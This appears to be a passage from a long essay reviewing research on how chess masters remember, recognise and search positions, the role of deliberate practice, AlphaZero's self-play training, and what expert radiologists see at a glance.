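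Each template may take hours to learn, and Gobet and Simon expect a master to have several thousand. But templates are quick to use. In the theory, it takes about eight seconds to store a new chunk in long-term memory and only about one second to fill a slot in a template. A template with its slots filled counts as one large chunk, which is consistent with the 15-piece chunks on the computer screen. The details are in long-term memory, so a distraction does not erase them. To remember five boards, a master needs only one template for each. On a random board no template fits, so the master can use only whatever small patterns happen to be there.

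### Two rival accounts

Anders Ericsson and Walter Kintsch proposed another explanation in 1995, called long-term working memory. They argued that experts learn to store new information in long-term memory quickly and to find it again using a framework prepared in advance. A person who memorises a shopping list by imagining each item in a different room of the house is using such a framework. For a chess player, the framework would be a mental board with 64 squares.

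The strongest evidence for a mental board comes from one experienced player who memorised a 40-move game without seeing a board. When the experimenters then named a square, the player said what was on it in about two seconds and was right more than 95% of the time. But masters who studied a random board of 26 pieces for a full minute still placed only about 17 correctly. If players could simply put each piece on its mental square, a random board should not be much harder than a real one.

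Gobet considers a looser version in which players attach whole patterns to the framework. It fits the results better, but only because it now relies mainly on pattern recognition, as his own theory does. Gobet is hardly a neutral judge, since he co-authored template theory, but the failure on random boards is clear without his interpretation.

Holding's theory gives more weight to search, evaluation and general knowledge. He holds that masters remember the gist of a position, largely in words, and don't need a large store of exact patterns. Two results in Gobet's review count against this. Masters still have a small advantage in recalling random boards, which have no gist. Players' recall also hardly changed when a task occupied their verbal memory as they looked at a position, but it fell by more than two thirds when the task occupied their visual and spatial memory.

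Holding was right that masters remember more than arrangements of pieces. Players recall a position better if they hear a general description of it first, and a description given afterwards helps less. The Psychonomic Society's *Knowledge is still power* reports that David Lane and Yu-Hsuan Chang have more recently argued that experts also draw on strategic knowledge that applies to positions with no visible pattern in common. Templates, which include plans, can account for part of this. Memory tests cannot settle Holding's other claim, that masters also search better, because it is about how they choose moves.

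### Is the master's way of seeing different in kind?

Nothing in these experiments suggests that masters have unusual mental equipment. When Soviet psychologists tested leading masters in the 1920s, the masters did better than other people only when the material involved chess. Chase and Simon's master and beginner also grouped pieces by the same relations. In both tasks, the frequencies with which the two players placed various kinds of pairs one after another had a correlation of 0.95, where 1 would be a perfect match.

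The master was somewhat faster than the beginner. While copying, both placed about two pieces per look, but when they looked back at the original, the master took 2.8 seconds on average to place the next piece and the beginner took 3.5. This difference is far too small to explain why the master remembered four times as many pieces.

On the memory task, a beginner given extra time can match the master. Chase and Simon let their players look at each real position repeatedly, for five seconds at a time, until they could rebuild it perfectly. The master needed three or four looks, and the beginner needed as many as 14, a total of only 70 seconds.

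A beginner who has memorised where every piece stands still does not know what matters in the position. In one experiment, players had to work out a position they could not see by asking questions about it. Novices asked where individual pieces were. Experts asked how the game had gone so far, what each side was planning and who had the better position. More time with the board would not by itself teach a novice to ask such questions, though years of study might. The extra-time test includes time to learn, so by that test the master's advantage is speed. But the master also represents the position differently from the beginner, which is one of the three meanings of "better in kind".

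Chase and Simon say that with practice, players come to simply see what they once worked out slowly and consciously. Masters may then find it hard to put into words. Gobet and Simon report that when de Groot and Gobet asked masters to describe positions, the masters talked about the opening and the main plans but almost never mentioned the clusters of pieces that show up in their recall. They may find the clusters too obvious to notice, or have no names for them. So a student who asks a master about a position will hear about the plan, but probably not about the patterns that brought it to mind.

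## Do stronger players think faster or choose better?

Memory tests show what masters know, but fast games are a better test of how they choose moves. A player recognises a familiar pattern in a second or two but can search ahead for as long as the clock allows, so a short time limit should impair search much more than recognition. Masters should therefore lose much of their advantage in fast games if they win mainly by searching more, but keep most of it if good moves simply come to mind.

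Giving a master a sixth of the usual time is like making the master think six times more slowly, so the loss of strength gives a rough idea of how much extra speed would help a human player.

### Kasparov against whole teams

The world champion Garry Kasparov sometimes played an entire national team of four to eight players at once. Against six opponents, he had about a sixth of the usual time for each game. Gobet and Simon (1996), in *The Roles of Recognition Processes and Look-Ahead Search*, found that he played only slightly worse in these matches than in ordinary tournaments. They concluded that recognition plays a much larger part in top-level chess than looking ahead.

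*Forward search, pattern recognition and visualization in expert chess* (Gobet, 2003) includes four more matches and puts Kasparov's median performance at 2682 Elo. The middle half of his results spanned about 200 points, so he played much better in some matches than in others.

Van Harreveld, Wagenmakers and van der Maas (2007), in *The effects of time pressure on chess skill*, take the loss to be about 100 rating points and question whether that is slight. It would have moved Kasparov from first in the world to about tenth at the time, and to about 60th by 2007, when more players had high ratings. He would have expected to score 36% against an opponent as strong as his normal self.

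Still, 100 points is a small loss for such a large cut in thinking time. If every sixfold change in thinking time were worth 100 points, a strong club player rated 800 points below Kasparov would need 6⁸, or about 1.7 million, times as long to play as well as he did. A three-minute move would take nearly ten years. This extrapolates too far from one champion's results, and a player who thought for that long would also learn more about chess. But the estimate suggests that searching longer, without new knowledge, is a very slow way for a weaker player to catch up.

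### Five-minute games

In blitz chess, each player has about five minutes for the whole game, less than 5% of the normal time. *The Effects of Speed on Skilled Chess Performance* (Burns, 2004) compared players' results in three samples of blitz tournaments with their ordinary ratings. Blitz results accounted for up to 81% of the variance in rating, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.9. A player's blitz results are therefore a very good guide to their strength in slow games.

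Blitz results could correlate strongly with ratings even if the other 95% of the time matters a lot. A correlation compares players with each other, and in a blitz game both players are short of time. Suppose three players are rated 2000, 2200 and 2400, and a shortage of time makes each of them play 300 points worse. The order and the gaps between them would stay the same, so blitz results would predict their ratings perfectly, even though all three were playing far worse chess.

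Players who recognise the most patterns may also search best, since both abilities improve with experience. Blitz results would then predict results in slow games even if blitz involved no search and slow games depended on it heavily.

Blitz games do involve search, though. In *There Is Time for Calculation in Speed Chess* (2016), Chang and Lane found that players make most moves very quickly and save their time for the important ones. A player who has five minutes for 40 moves and makes 30 of them in two seconds each has 24 seconds for each of the other ten, which is long enough to work through several lines. Stronger players also calculated more, and more accurately. In *It Takes More Than Practice and Experience to Become a Chess Master* (2018), Chang and Lane think that players in simultaneous exhibitions probably divide their time in the same way, which would weaken the evidence from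 Kasparov's matches too.

Burns calls search "undoubtedly important". He predicted that fast games would limit search and so make players more equal, but less so among strong players. His data supported both predictions.

Van Harreveld and colleagues agree that fast games make players more equal, but not that strong players are less affected by time pressure. They studied games at different speeds on an online chess server, where players ranged from weak to strong, and in world championship matches. In both, the difference in skill between two players predicted the result less well as the time got shorter. They concluded that slow processes such as search matter at least as much to strong players as to weak ones. Part of the effect could be bad luck, because a hurried player sometimes makes a careless mistake or runs out of time in a winning position. But if strong players depended almost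 entirely on recognition, they should have kept more of their advantage.

### What grandmasters lose by playing faster

Looking at the moves themselves avoids the problem that both players are short of time. In 2003 Christopher Chabris and Eliot Hearst used a chess program to find blunders that top grandmasters made over six years of a tournament in Monaco. They counted a move as a blunder if the program rated it at least 1.5 pawns worse than the best move available. The grandmasters played rapid games there, with less than 30 seconds per move on average, and blindfold games, in which they could not see the position, at about the same speed. Chabris and Hearst compared these with slow games between the same players, at about three minutes per move.

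| Type of game | Average time per move | Blunders per 1,000 moves |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | about 3 minutes | 5.02 |
| Rapid | under 30 seconds | 6.85 |
| Rapid, blindfold | under 30 seconds | 7.63 |

The grandmasters made significantly fewer blunders in slow games than in rapid games, whether ordinary or blindfold. The difference between the two kinds of rapid game could have been chance. The pattern was the same when Chabris and Hearst counted only worse mistakes, of three, six or nine pawns. They took this as evidence that search matters more than Chase and Simon had claimed.

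Gobet drew the opposite conclusion from the same numbers in an unpublished reply. The players had less than a sixth of the time but made only 36.5% more blunders, or about two more in every thousand moves. If their play depended mainly on search, he argued, examining a sixth as many positions should have harmed it more.

That argument is weaker than it looks, because the depth of a search grows only with the logarithm of the number of positions searched. The formula is *d* = log *N* / log *b*, where *d* is the depth, *N* is the number of positions and *b* is the number of options considered at each turn. A sixfold cut in *N* reduces the depth by 2.6 moves for a player who considers two options at every turn, and by only half a move for a player who considers all 35. Even a player who did nothing but search should therefore lose much less than five sixths of their strength. Nobody has worked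 out how many extra blunders to expect under either theory, and Gobet says the increase can't be called large or small without such a prediction.

At these rates, a grandmaster who plays 40 moves per game would blunder about 20 times in 100 slow games and 27 times in 100 rapid ones. One of those seven extra blunders could easily decide a tournament. The count leaves out small mistakes, which Gobet thinks decide more games at this level than blunders do.

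Mistakes also depend on the position. Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan found that the share of available moves that are blunders can predict mistakes better than a player's skill or remaining time, according to Pacific Standard's *Why Do People Make Mistakes in Chess (or Medicine or Driving)?* (2016). Grandmasters short of time could therefore keep their blunders down by choosing simpler positions, while still playing less well than usual.

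### How far strong players look ahead

De Groot's early finding that masters search little more than weaker players seemed to show that their advantage comes from recognition. He concluded that the former world champion Max Euwe understood a position better after five seconds than a strong amateur did after 15 minutes, 180 times as long.

But how much a player searches depends on how much the position requires. Campitelli and Gobet (2004) found that stronger players given complex positions searched deeper, examined positions faster and considered more of them in total. Some figures for strong masters were ten times higher than in earlier studies. The players' memory, practice and decisions under a ten-second limit were much like those of players in previous research, so the higher figures did not come from an unusual sample. Campitelli and Gobet concluded that earlier work had vastly underestimated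 how much experts can search.

Strong players sometimes need a lot of time. At the 2026 Candidates Tournament, which decides who will challenge the world champion, Hikaru Nakamura spent just under 68 minutes on one position, according to the Chess.com blog *Science of Chess*. A grandmaster could suggest a sensible move there within seconds, but Nakamura evidently thought the first sensible move might not be good enough.

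### A simpler game that researchers can model

Chess is so complicated that researchers struggle to tell from a player's moves how far ahead the player looked. In *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay*, van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues (2023) instead used an enlarged version of noughts and crosses. Two players take turns placing pieces on a 4-by-9 board, and the first to get four in a row wins. The rules take a minute to learn, but the game has about 12 quadrillion possible unfinished positions.

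The researchers wrote a program to imitate how people play the game. The program gives each position a quick score by counting features of the board and multiplying each count by a weight. It then looks ahead along the line of play that currently seems best for both sides, and drops moves with low scores. To imitate lapses of attention, it leaves out some features at random. The researchers adjusted the weights, the amount of search and the rate of oversights to match a particular person's choices as closely as possible. The program then predicted about 41% of that person's other moves. When 30 people who knew the game watched short clips of play, they could tell the program from human players only 55% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

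Another 30 people played against computer opponents over five sessions and improved by 90 Elo points on average. The researchers attribute 36 points of this to deeper planning and 46 to fewer oversights. The players' judgement of which features matter did not improve, and it reduced the gain by about 7 points. These estimates do not add up to 90 because the model does not account for all of the improvement. By the last session, players were looking about one move further ahead than in the first, and they were playing faster.

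Over their first 100 games, 1,000 users of a mobile app showed the same increase in depth and attention. Their judgement also improved, perhaps because it was worse to begin with.

In a direct test of the effect of time, 30 people had 5, 10 or 20 seconds per move. With 20 seconds, they looked about 0.6 of a move further ahead than with 5, but they did not play any better. According to the model, they also overlooked more features when they had longer, which cancelled the benefit. Five sessions of practice, by contrast, let them look further ahead in less time.

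The estimates of planning depth depend on the model, which puts most people at four to six moves, more than players themselves report. Van Opheusden and colleagues explain that only the first few of those moves are a definite plan, and that a version of the model that stops searching sooner gives lower estimates. Depth increased with practice in every version they tried. It is less certain how far this result applies to chess, where players need years to learn many of the important features. Van Opheusden and colleagues expect better judgement of features to matter more there. Gobet has long argued for the importance of recognition, but he and Waters accept in *Searching for answers* (2023) that players of the simpler game used in the study search deeper as they improve.

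### How recognition makes search deeper

The finding is compatible with Gobet's view because recognition can help a player search deeper. In a memory test, the more experienced players of van Opheusden's game were better at reconstructing exactly the features the model uses to score positions. If players see these features more clearly, they can judge each position faster and so consider more positions before moving, but this added speed is limited to this game.

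Recognition also reduces the number of moves worth considering, which lets a person search deeper, just as it does a program. A player who has time to imagine 60 positions and considers three options at every turn can look 3.7 moves ahead. If the player can safely ignore one of the three each time, that rises to 5.9 moves. Without better selection, the player would have to think 11 times as fast to see that far.

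For this to work, players must recognise patterns in positions that they only imagine. *Pattern Recognition Makes Search Possible* (Gobet and Simon, 1998) points out that Chase and Simon's theory included this from the start. A pattern on the board suggests a move, the player imagines making it, and patterns in the resulting position suggest what might happen next.

Holding and Reynolds asked players to choose moves in random positions. Stronger players remembered the positions no better than weaker players but found better moves, which looks like evidence that they can search skilfully without familiar patterns. Gobet and Simon reply that familiar patterns can still appear a few moves later. A memory test on the first position would not detect these later patterns.

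Gobet's *A pattern-recognition theory of search in expert problem solving* (1997) suggests that templates help search in three ways: they let players store imagined positions in long-term memory quickly, make up for details that fade from the mental picture, and let players think about types of position as well as single moves. In his computer model, average search depth increases with skill. The theory does not predict that masters always search further, because a master who recognises that a position is lost can stop where a beginner would have to keep going. With 150,000 chunks, roughly a grandmaster's level, 62% of the moves the model considers come from templates, 23% from other chunks and 15% from general rules of thumb.

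Recognition can also mislead players. Saariluoma gave players positions that contained both a familiar forced checkmate and a shorter but unusual one, and they tended to choose the familiar one. A much faster player with the same habits might make the same choice, if the familiar answer came to mind first and seemed good enough to stop searching.

### Knowing when to think

Strong players also seem to be better at deciding which moves deserve their time. In *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation*, Russek, Acosta-Kane and colleagues (2025) analysed more than 12 million online games. For each position, they used a chess program to find the move that looks best after searching one move ahead and the move that looks best after searching 15 ahead. The difference between the two moves' chances of winning shows how much a player can gain by thinking.

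Players spent longer on positions where they had more to gain from deeper search. In ten-minute games, they spent about 6.7 seconds longer on a move when deeper search would improve their chances by 40 percentage points than when it would make no difference. The link between thinking time and potential gain was weak for individual moves, but stronger in better players at every time limit.

In *Exploring resource-rational planning under time pressure in online chess*, Kuperwajs, Russek and colleagues (2025) studied how extra time affects the quality of players' moves. They chose two positions that had come up thousands of times in games, with time limits from one minute per player to 15 minutes plus 10 seconds per move. In one position, the obvious move was best, and extra time made no difference. In the other, a better move was harder to find. Weaker players chose much better moves there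 when they had more time, while stronger players already chose quite good moves in one-minute games and improved less.

In that position, extra time could make up for some of the weaker players' lack of skill, but not all of it, since the stronger players still chose better moves overall. The comparison is limited because it covers only two positions, and people who prefer slow games may differ from people who prefer fast ones. But it fits the results from Monaco and from blitz. Extra time helps when a player's first idea is wrong and more search would reveal the mistake, and a stronger player's first idea is wrong less often.

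### Are strong players quick at everything?

If strong players simply had faster minds, they should also do well on speed tests unrelated to chess. *The relationship between cognitive ability and chess skill* (Burgoyne, Sala and colleagues, 2016) combined 19 studies with 1,779 participants in total. Some of these studies measured processing speed, using reaction times or simple tasks such as comparing strings of letters as quickly as possible.

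Processing speed had a correlation of 0.24 with chess skill, so it accounts for only about 6% of the variance in skill. The correlations were almost the same for short-term memory (0.25) and fluid reasoning (0.24), which is the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. Numerical ability had a stronger correlation, at 0.35. If players' ratings had a standard deviation of 200 points, someone whose processing speed was one standard deviation above average would have an expected rating only about 48 points above average.

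Even this link could arise because quick thinkers learn chess faster or are more likely to keep playing, rather than because they search faster during a game. For fluid reasoning, the only ability with enough data to compare groups, the correlation with chess skill was 0.32 among young players and 0.11 among adults. It was also lower among players with official rankings than among those without. General ability may therefore matter most while people are learning. But ranked players may also be more alike, which would lower the correlation by itself.

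A master's speed at chess is therefore mostly specific to chess. Masters can judge a position quickly because they have seen many like it, and an ordinary person with very fast reactions would not have that advantage. But people differ only modestly in processing speed, so we cannot learn from these studies how well someone would play if they thought a thousand times faster than anyone else.

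## What does practice change, and can speed replace it?

Chess masters need years to gain the experience behind their quick judgements. A machine that practised faster could gain it sooner and use it in every later game. Its speed during training would then improve its judgement during play.

The psychologist K. Anders Ericsson and his colleagues had a college student practise memorising random digits for more than 200 hours. The number he could remember rose from a typical seven to 79, as Hambrick, Macnamara and Oswald recount in *Is the Deliberate Practice View Defensible?* (2020). When the experimenters switched to letters, he could remember only about six. Practice had taught him to group digits into familiar units, much as chess masters group pieces, but it had not enlarged his working memory.

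### The violinists of West Berlin

In 1993 Ericsson, Ralf Krampe and Clemens Tesch-Römer argued that practice explains most of the difference between good performers and great ones. They studied 30 violin students in West Berlin. Professors at a music academy picked ten who might become international soloists and ten who were merely good. Another ten came from a department that mainly trained music teachers and had lower admission standards. Each student estimated how many hours a week they had practised alone in every year since taking up the violin.

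The better groups had practised more. Ericsson and his colleagues concluded that differences in practice could largely explain differences in performance, and they rejected any important role for innate ability, apart from height and body size in some sports.

*Deliberate Practice and Proposed Limits on the Effects of Practice* (Ericsson and Harwell, 2019) gives four criteria for deliberate practice, the name for the most useful kind of training. A qualified teacher works with one student and chooses something the student can improve before the next lesson. The student knows the goal, such as how a passage should sound. The exercise gives immediate feedback, and the student can keep trying until the passage sounds right. Ericsson and Harwell use "purposeful practice" for similar work without a regular teacher, such as studying chess alone, and "naïve practice" for just playing a lot.

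The journalist Malcolm Gladwell turned the Berlin study into a rule that expertise takes 10,000 hours. Ericsson and Harwell reply that there is no fixed number, and that winning an international piano competition takes closer to 25,000 hours.

In *The role of deliberate practice in expert performance*, Macnamara and Maitra (2019) repeated the study with 39 violinists in Cleveland. This time, the interviewers did not know which group a violinist belonged to, and the violinists did not know what the study was about.

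| Group | Hours alone by age 18, Berlin | Hours alone by age 18, Cleveland |
|---|---|---|
| Best | 7,410 | 8,224 |
| Good | 5,301 | 9,844 |
| Less accomplished | 3,420 | 4,558 |

In the Cleveland study, the good violinists had practised more than the best ones, though the difference could have been chance. Practice explained 26% of the variance in skill, compared with 48% in the Berlin study. Both studies were small, and the Cleveland students had entered far more competitions, so they may have been better players overall than the Berlin students. Macnamara and Maitra suggest that practice may explain less of the difference in skill between players at that level.

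### How much do hours explain?

Chess players also differ widely in how much practice they need. Gobet and Campitelli surveyed players at a Buenos Aires chess club in 2007. According to Hambrick and colleagues, one player reached master level after 3,016 hours of practice, while another needed 23,608. When Hambrick and colleagues combined several studies and allowed for measurement error, practice explained 34% of the variance in chess skill and 30% in music.

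Macnamara (2014), working with Hambrick and Oswald, then combined 88 studies from many fields. In the corrected figures, practice explained 24% of the variance in games, 23% in music, 20% in sports, 5% in education and 1% in professions. (The figures first published were 26%, 21%, 18%, 4% and under 1%.)

Ericsson and Harwell object that much of this was not deliberate practice. One of the studies, for example, counted the hours that nursing students spent in lectures and seminars. Ericsson and Harwell kept only 14 of the 157 results, those where people had practised alone or with individual coaching to improve the skill being measured. In those 14, the average correlation between practice and performance was 0.54, so practice explained 29% of the variance in performance.

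They then corrected for the fact that people misremember how much they practised and that performance varies from day to day. The standard correction is

corrected correlation = observed correlation / √(*R*₁ × *R*₂),

where *R*₁ and *R*₂ are the reliabilities of the two measures, and 1 means no random error. Ericsson and Harwell assumed 0.6 for practice and 0.8 for performance. This gives 0.54/√0.48, or 0.78, which means that practice explains 61% of the variance.

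Hambrick and colleagues point out that Ericsson had elsewhere reported reliabilities of 0.7 to 0.8 for practice estimates. With 0.8 for both measures, practice explains only 46% of the variance. Ericsson and Harwell have a reason for using a lower figure, since the checks against diaries cover recent practice and people probably remember childhood practice less well. But then whether practice explains most of the variance depends on a reliability that nobody has measured.

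The reanalysis also gives little support for the idea that a teacher is essential. The correlation between practice and performance was 0.56 when a teacher guided the practice and 0.51 without one, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

All these percentages measure differences between people. Hambrick and colleagues explain that everyone could improve with practice even if hours of practice didn't predict who is best. A player who learns eight times as fast as another may well be stronger despite practising less. For a machine that practises quickly, the relevant measure is how much a single learner gains from more practice. Hambrick and colleagues consider it uncontroversial that this gain can be massive.

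More practice does not always bring more skill, though. In one study that Ericsson and Harwell describe, older expert pianists had practised alone for an average of 57,739 hours and young experts for 17,927, but the older pianists played no better. Ericsson and Harwell think most of the extra practice only maintained the skill they already had. Age may also have cancelled some of the benefit.

The age at which people practise also seems to matter. *The Impact of Domain-Specific Experience on Chess Skill* (Burgoyne, Nye and colleagues, 2019) reanalysed data on 377 players and found that those who took up chess seriously at a younger age reached higher peak ratings, even after accounting for experience and instruction. The paper also cites Gobet and Campitelli's finding that about one in four players who started seriously before age 13 reached international level, compared with one in 55 of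 those who started later. This complicates the extra-time test, because the extra years it gives an expert to learn would come late in life, when they may help less.

The world's best performers had practised their own discipline less than people just below them, and had spent more time on other disciplines when young. Güllich, Barth and colleagues (2025) report this in *Recent discoveries on the acquisition of the highest levels of human performance*, which reviewed data on 34,839 top performers, including Olympic champions, Nobel laureates and leading chess players. The same pattern could appear even if everyone benefited from practising, because someone with less talent may need more practice to get near the top at all.

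### Millions of games in nine hours

AlphaZero, a program from the AI company DeepMind, is a clear example of very fast practice. It learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi by playing against itself, starting with only the rules. Silver, Hubert and colleagues describe the method in *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*.

AlphaZero has a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers. The network looks at a position, gives each legal move a probability and predicts the result of the game. A look-ahead search then tries out the promising moves and usually arrives at a better set of probabilities. After the game, training adjusts the network to reduce the error

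(*z* − *v*)² − Σ π log *p*.

Here *v* is the result that the network predicted and *z* is the actual result, which is 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. For each move, *p* is the network's probability and π is the probability after the search. The sum covers all legal moves. (The full formula also has a term that discourages extreme values in the network.)

Suppose the network gives a bishop sacrifice a probability of 5%, but the search raises it to 60%. That move contributes −0.6 × log 0.05, or about 1.8, to the error. If the network had given it 60%, the contribution would have been only 0.3. Training reduces this error by moving the network's first guess closer to the result of the search. The next time a similar position arises, the network rates the sacrifice highly before any search, and the search can use its time to look further ahead. Chase and Simon described something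 similar in people, who come to see at a glance what they once had to work out.

AlphaZero trained on chess for about nine hours, with 5,000 specialised chips generating the games. After four hours, it was already stronger than Stockfish, a champion chess program. DeepMind (2018) puts the number of practice games in the millions. A summary of a physics forum discussion, *Mind boggling machine learning results from AlphaZero*, gives 44 million for chess. A forum is a weak source, but the figure is plausible given the training data. Silver and colleagues report 700,000 training steps with 4,096 positions each, or about 2.9 billion positions, which would be about 65 positions per game if there were 44 million games.

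A person who played five games every day for 50 years would play about 91,000 games. AlphaZero played as many as 480 such people would, averaging nearly 1,400 games per second. At an hour per game, one person would need about 5,000 years without a break to play that many.

AlphaZero learned far less from each game than a person does. The Buenos Aires player who became a master fastest needed 3,016 hours of practice. If all of that practice had been one-hour games, AlphaZero would have played as many in just over two seconds at the start of its training, when its moves were presumably still close to random. The comparison somewhat overstates how much the person learned from each game, because people also learn from other people's experience, through coaches and books.

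Much of AlphaZero's speed came from using many chips at once, and in that respect it resembles Bostrom's collective superintelligence. But every game those chips played helped to train the same network, whereas a club of 5,000 people could not combine their games into the judgement of one player.

AlphaZero played 1,000 games against Stockfish, winning 155 and losing six. It examined about 60,000 positions per second, while Stockfish examined 60 million. AlphaZero's advantage therefore came from choosing and judging positions better, which it had learned to do through practice.

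This blurs the line between speed and kind. No one can get 5,000 years of practice in a working life, so a player who tried to match AlphaZero in the same way would fail the extra-time test. A copy of a human brain running a thousand times faster could fit those years into five, though it might stop improving long before the end, as the older pianists apparently did. In both cases practice is still necessary, and speed makes it possible to do more of it than any person could.

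Practice on this scale can also produce knowledge nobody knows how to write down. *Learning to Play* (2026) notes that no one had found good rules of thumb for programming a computer to play Go, so programs had to learn from games.

### When more practice stops helping

Chess is unusually easy to practise because every game ends with a clear result. In video recordings described by Ericsson and Harwell, children aged seven to nine practising music alone could not recognise their own mistakes, so they played through the piece a few times and hardly improved. Practising a thousand times faster would not have helped them, because they still would not have known what to correct.

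In 2009 the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein set out when to trust an expert's intuition. Kahneman was known for studying errors of judgement, and Klein for studying experts such as fire commanders, who often make good decisions quickly. They agreed that intuition can be trusted when the situation contains regular patterns that predict what will happen and the expert has had enough practice, with good feedback, to learn them. Chess meets both conditions, but picking shares and making long-range political forecasts usually do not, however confident the expert feels.

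Macnamara's meta-analysis offers some support. In the figures first published, practice explained 24% of the variance in highly predictable activities such as running, 12% in moderately predictable ones such as fencing, and 4% in unpredictable ones such as handling an emergency in an aircraft. The meta-analysis defined predictability by how much a situation can change while someone is acting. This is related to Kahneman and Klein's conditions but not the same.

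If the same conditions apply to machines, fast practice should let them surpass people first in games, programming and formal mathematics. The rules determine who won a game, tests show whether a program works, and a computer can check every step of a formal proof, so feedback can come quickly enough for a very fast learner. Feedback in medicine comes too slowly for such a learner because patients take time to respond. A program could practise on simulated patients instead, but it would also learn the simulation's mistakes.

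Results from 2025 and 2026 mostly fit this prediction. AI is now superhuman in parts of mathematics, but it did badly in the open-ended research test that Kapoor and colleagues describe. In persuasion and forecasting, its advantage over the best people is mainly speed, and it has not shown the kind of superior judgement that AlphaZero did.

But this evidence cannot isolate the effect of feedback, because none of these studies compared systems trained with good feedback to systems trained with bad feedback. There may also be less room to improve on people at persuasion and forecasting than at chess. Forecasting would be a good way to test these two explanations, because developers can give a system immediate feedback on events that took months to unfold by training it on past questions whose answers it has not seen. If slow feedback is the main obstacle, such systems should forecast much better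 than the best human teams. If they level off near the human level even with plenty of past questions, the remaining error is more likely to be due to chance.

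## Do machines see what expert eyes see?

Practice also changes how much a person takes in at a glance. Psychologists study this by tracking people's eyes, or by showing them a picture for a fraction of a second, too briefly for conscious reasoning. If an expert misses something after a long look and a machine finds it, speed is unlikely to explain the machine's advantage.

### One look at a chessboard

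*Visual Span in Expert Chess Players* (Reingold, Charness and colleagues, 2001) measured how much of a board players can use at once. A screen switched back and forth between two positions that differed by one piece, and the player had to find the piece that kept changing. An eye-tracker tracked where the player was looking, and the computer hid every piece outside a circle around that point. The researchers adjusted the circle to find the smallest one that did not slow the player down.

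The task requires no chess knowledge, because the player only has to notice that one piece has changed into another, such as a knight into a bishop. On positions from real games, experts had a much larger circle than intermediate players or novices and found the change faster. Their advantage disappeared when the researchers shuffled the pieces among the same squares.

In a second experiment, 40 other players looked at a nine-square board and decided whether the king was in check. Experts took 0.86 seconds on average and novices 1.21. Experts answered without moving their eyes in 15.9% of trials, compared with 2.6% for intermediate players and 1.6% for novices. In the other trials, each look lasted about as long for experts (274 milliseconds) as for novices (281). Experts were faster because they needed fewer looks, and they often looked between the pieces instead of at each one in turn.

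Experts also find the important part of the board sooner. De Groot and Gobet showed players a position for five seconds and found that masters looked more often at the squares that mattered (Gobet, 1998, *Chess Players' Thinking Revisited*). In *Expert vs. novice differences in the detection of relevant information*, Sheridan and Reingold (2014) changed a bishop into a knight so that the best move was in a different part of the board. On their first visit to the relevant area, experts looked at 2.2 points on average before moving on, compared with 1.4 in the irrelevant area. Novices looked at about two points in each. But by the end, novices who found the best move had also spent longer on the relevant area, so they too focused on it when given more time.

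### What radiologists see in a fraction of a second

In 1975 Harold Kundel and Calvin Nodine showed radiologists chest X-rays for a fifth of a second, too short a time to search the image. The radiologists noticed more than 70% of the abnormalities, according to Bilalić, Grottenthaler and colleagues (2022), in *Spotting lesions in thorax X-rays at a glance*. That figure means little without the number of false alarms, so researchers use a measure that takes account of both:

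d′ = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate).

The hit rate is the share of abnormal images the reader calls abnormal, and the false-alarm rate is the share of normal images the reader calls abnormal. The function *z* converts each share into a distance from the middle of a bell curve. Guessing gives a d′ of 0. Raat, Farr and colleagues (2021), in *Comparable prediction of breast cancer risk from a glimpse*, put Kundel and Nodine's result at 1.0 for the glimpse and 2.5 when the radiologists could look freely. A reader who makes both kinds of mistake equally often would be right 69% of the time at a d′ of 1.0 and 89% of the time at 2.5.

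When Bilalić, Grottenthaler and colleagues repeated the test, final-year medical students could only guess. Radiologists did better than chance, and better still when they had half a second to look. The extra time did not help them when the X-rays were upside down. People have similar trouble with upside-down faces, which they normally recognise as a whole.

Radiologists can sometimes sense that an image is abnormal without knowing where the problem is. *Radiologists can detect the 'gist' of breast cancer before any overt signs* (Brennan, Gandomkar and colleagues, 2018) describes an earlier experiment in which radiologists distinguished normal from abnormal mammograms (breast X-rays) better than chance but located the abnormality no better than chance. *Exploring the effect of context and expertise on attention*, however, reports that a quarter of a second was enough both to detect a mass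 and to locate it.

Brennan and colleagues then showed 23 radiologists 200 mammograms for half a second each. They measured performance by the AUC (area under the curve), the chance that a reader rates a randomly chosen abnormal image higher than a randomly chosen normal one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect reader scores 1. The median radiologist scored 0.81 on breasts with cancer and about 0.64 on the healthy breasts of women with cancer in the other breast. On mammograms from women who later developed cancer but had no visible sign of it yet, the median was 0.555, and 20 of the 23 radiologists scored above 0.5.

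A medical test that scored 0.555 would be a poor one, and first impressions are also inconsistent. *Reliability of radiologists' first impression when interpreting a screening mammogram* reports that 39 radiologists rated the same images twice, and only 13 were consistent enough to meet the usual minimum standard.

Raat and colleagues gave one group of radiologists half a second to look at mammograms and let another group look for as long as they liked, and found no consistent difference between the groups' impressions. However, they asked the second group to go by gut feeling and not to search the image in detail. The experiment therefore shows that a first impression doesn't get stronger just because the image stays on the screen, but it doesn't show what a radiologist could find in an hour of careful study.

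Machines can detect at least part of what produces these impressions. *Computer-extracted global radiomic features can predict the radiologists’ first impression* (2023) found that computer measurements of a whole mammogram predict how abnormal it will seem to radiologists at first glance.

### What trained eyes miss

Trained attention can also miss things. In *The Invisible Gorilla Strikes Again*, Drew and colleagues (2013) asked 24 radiologists to look for nodules, small lumps that may be cancer, in lung scans. The last scan contained a picture of a gorilla 48 times the size of an average nodule. Twenty did not report it, although they spent an average of 5.8 seconds on the slices that contained it. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* reports that 12 of the 20 had looked straight at it.

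The experts may have missed the gorilla more because they were looking for something else than because of their expertise. *The invisible 800-pound gorilla* (2023) argues that expertise can increase this kind of blindness, but notes that none of the novices in Drew's experiment saw the gorilla. Missing a gorilla doesn't harm a patient, but *Inattentional blindness in medicine* (2024) describes similar experiments in which the unexpected object was a real medical finding, such as a large breast mass. A program that can only mark nodules would not report the gorilla either.

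Radiologists also miss things they are looking for. Kundel and Nodine's group found that radiologists had looked directly and for a long time at about 65% of the tumours they missed. They looked at missed tumours for 2.4 seconds on average, almost as long as at the tumours they reported. In that 65% of cases, they failed to recognise the tumour, and looking even longer might not have helped.

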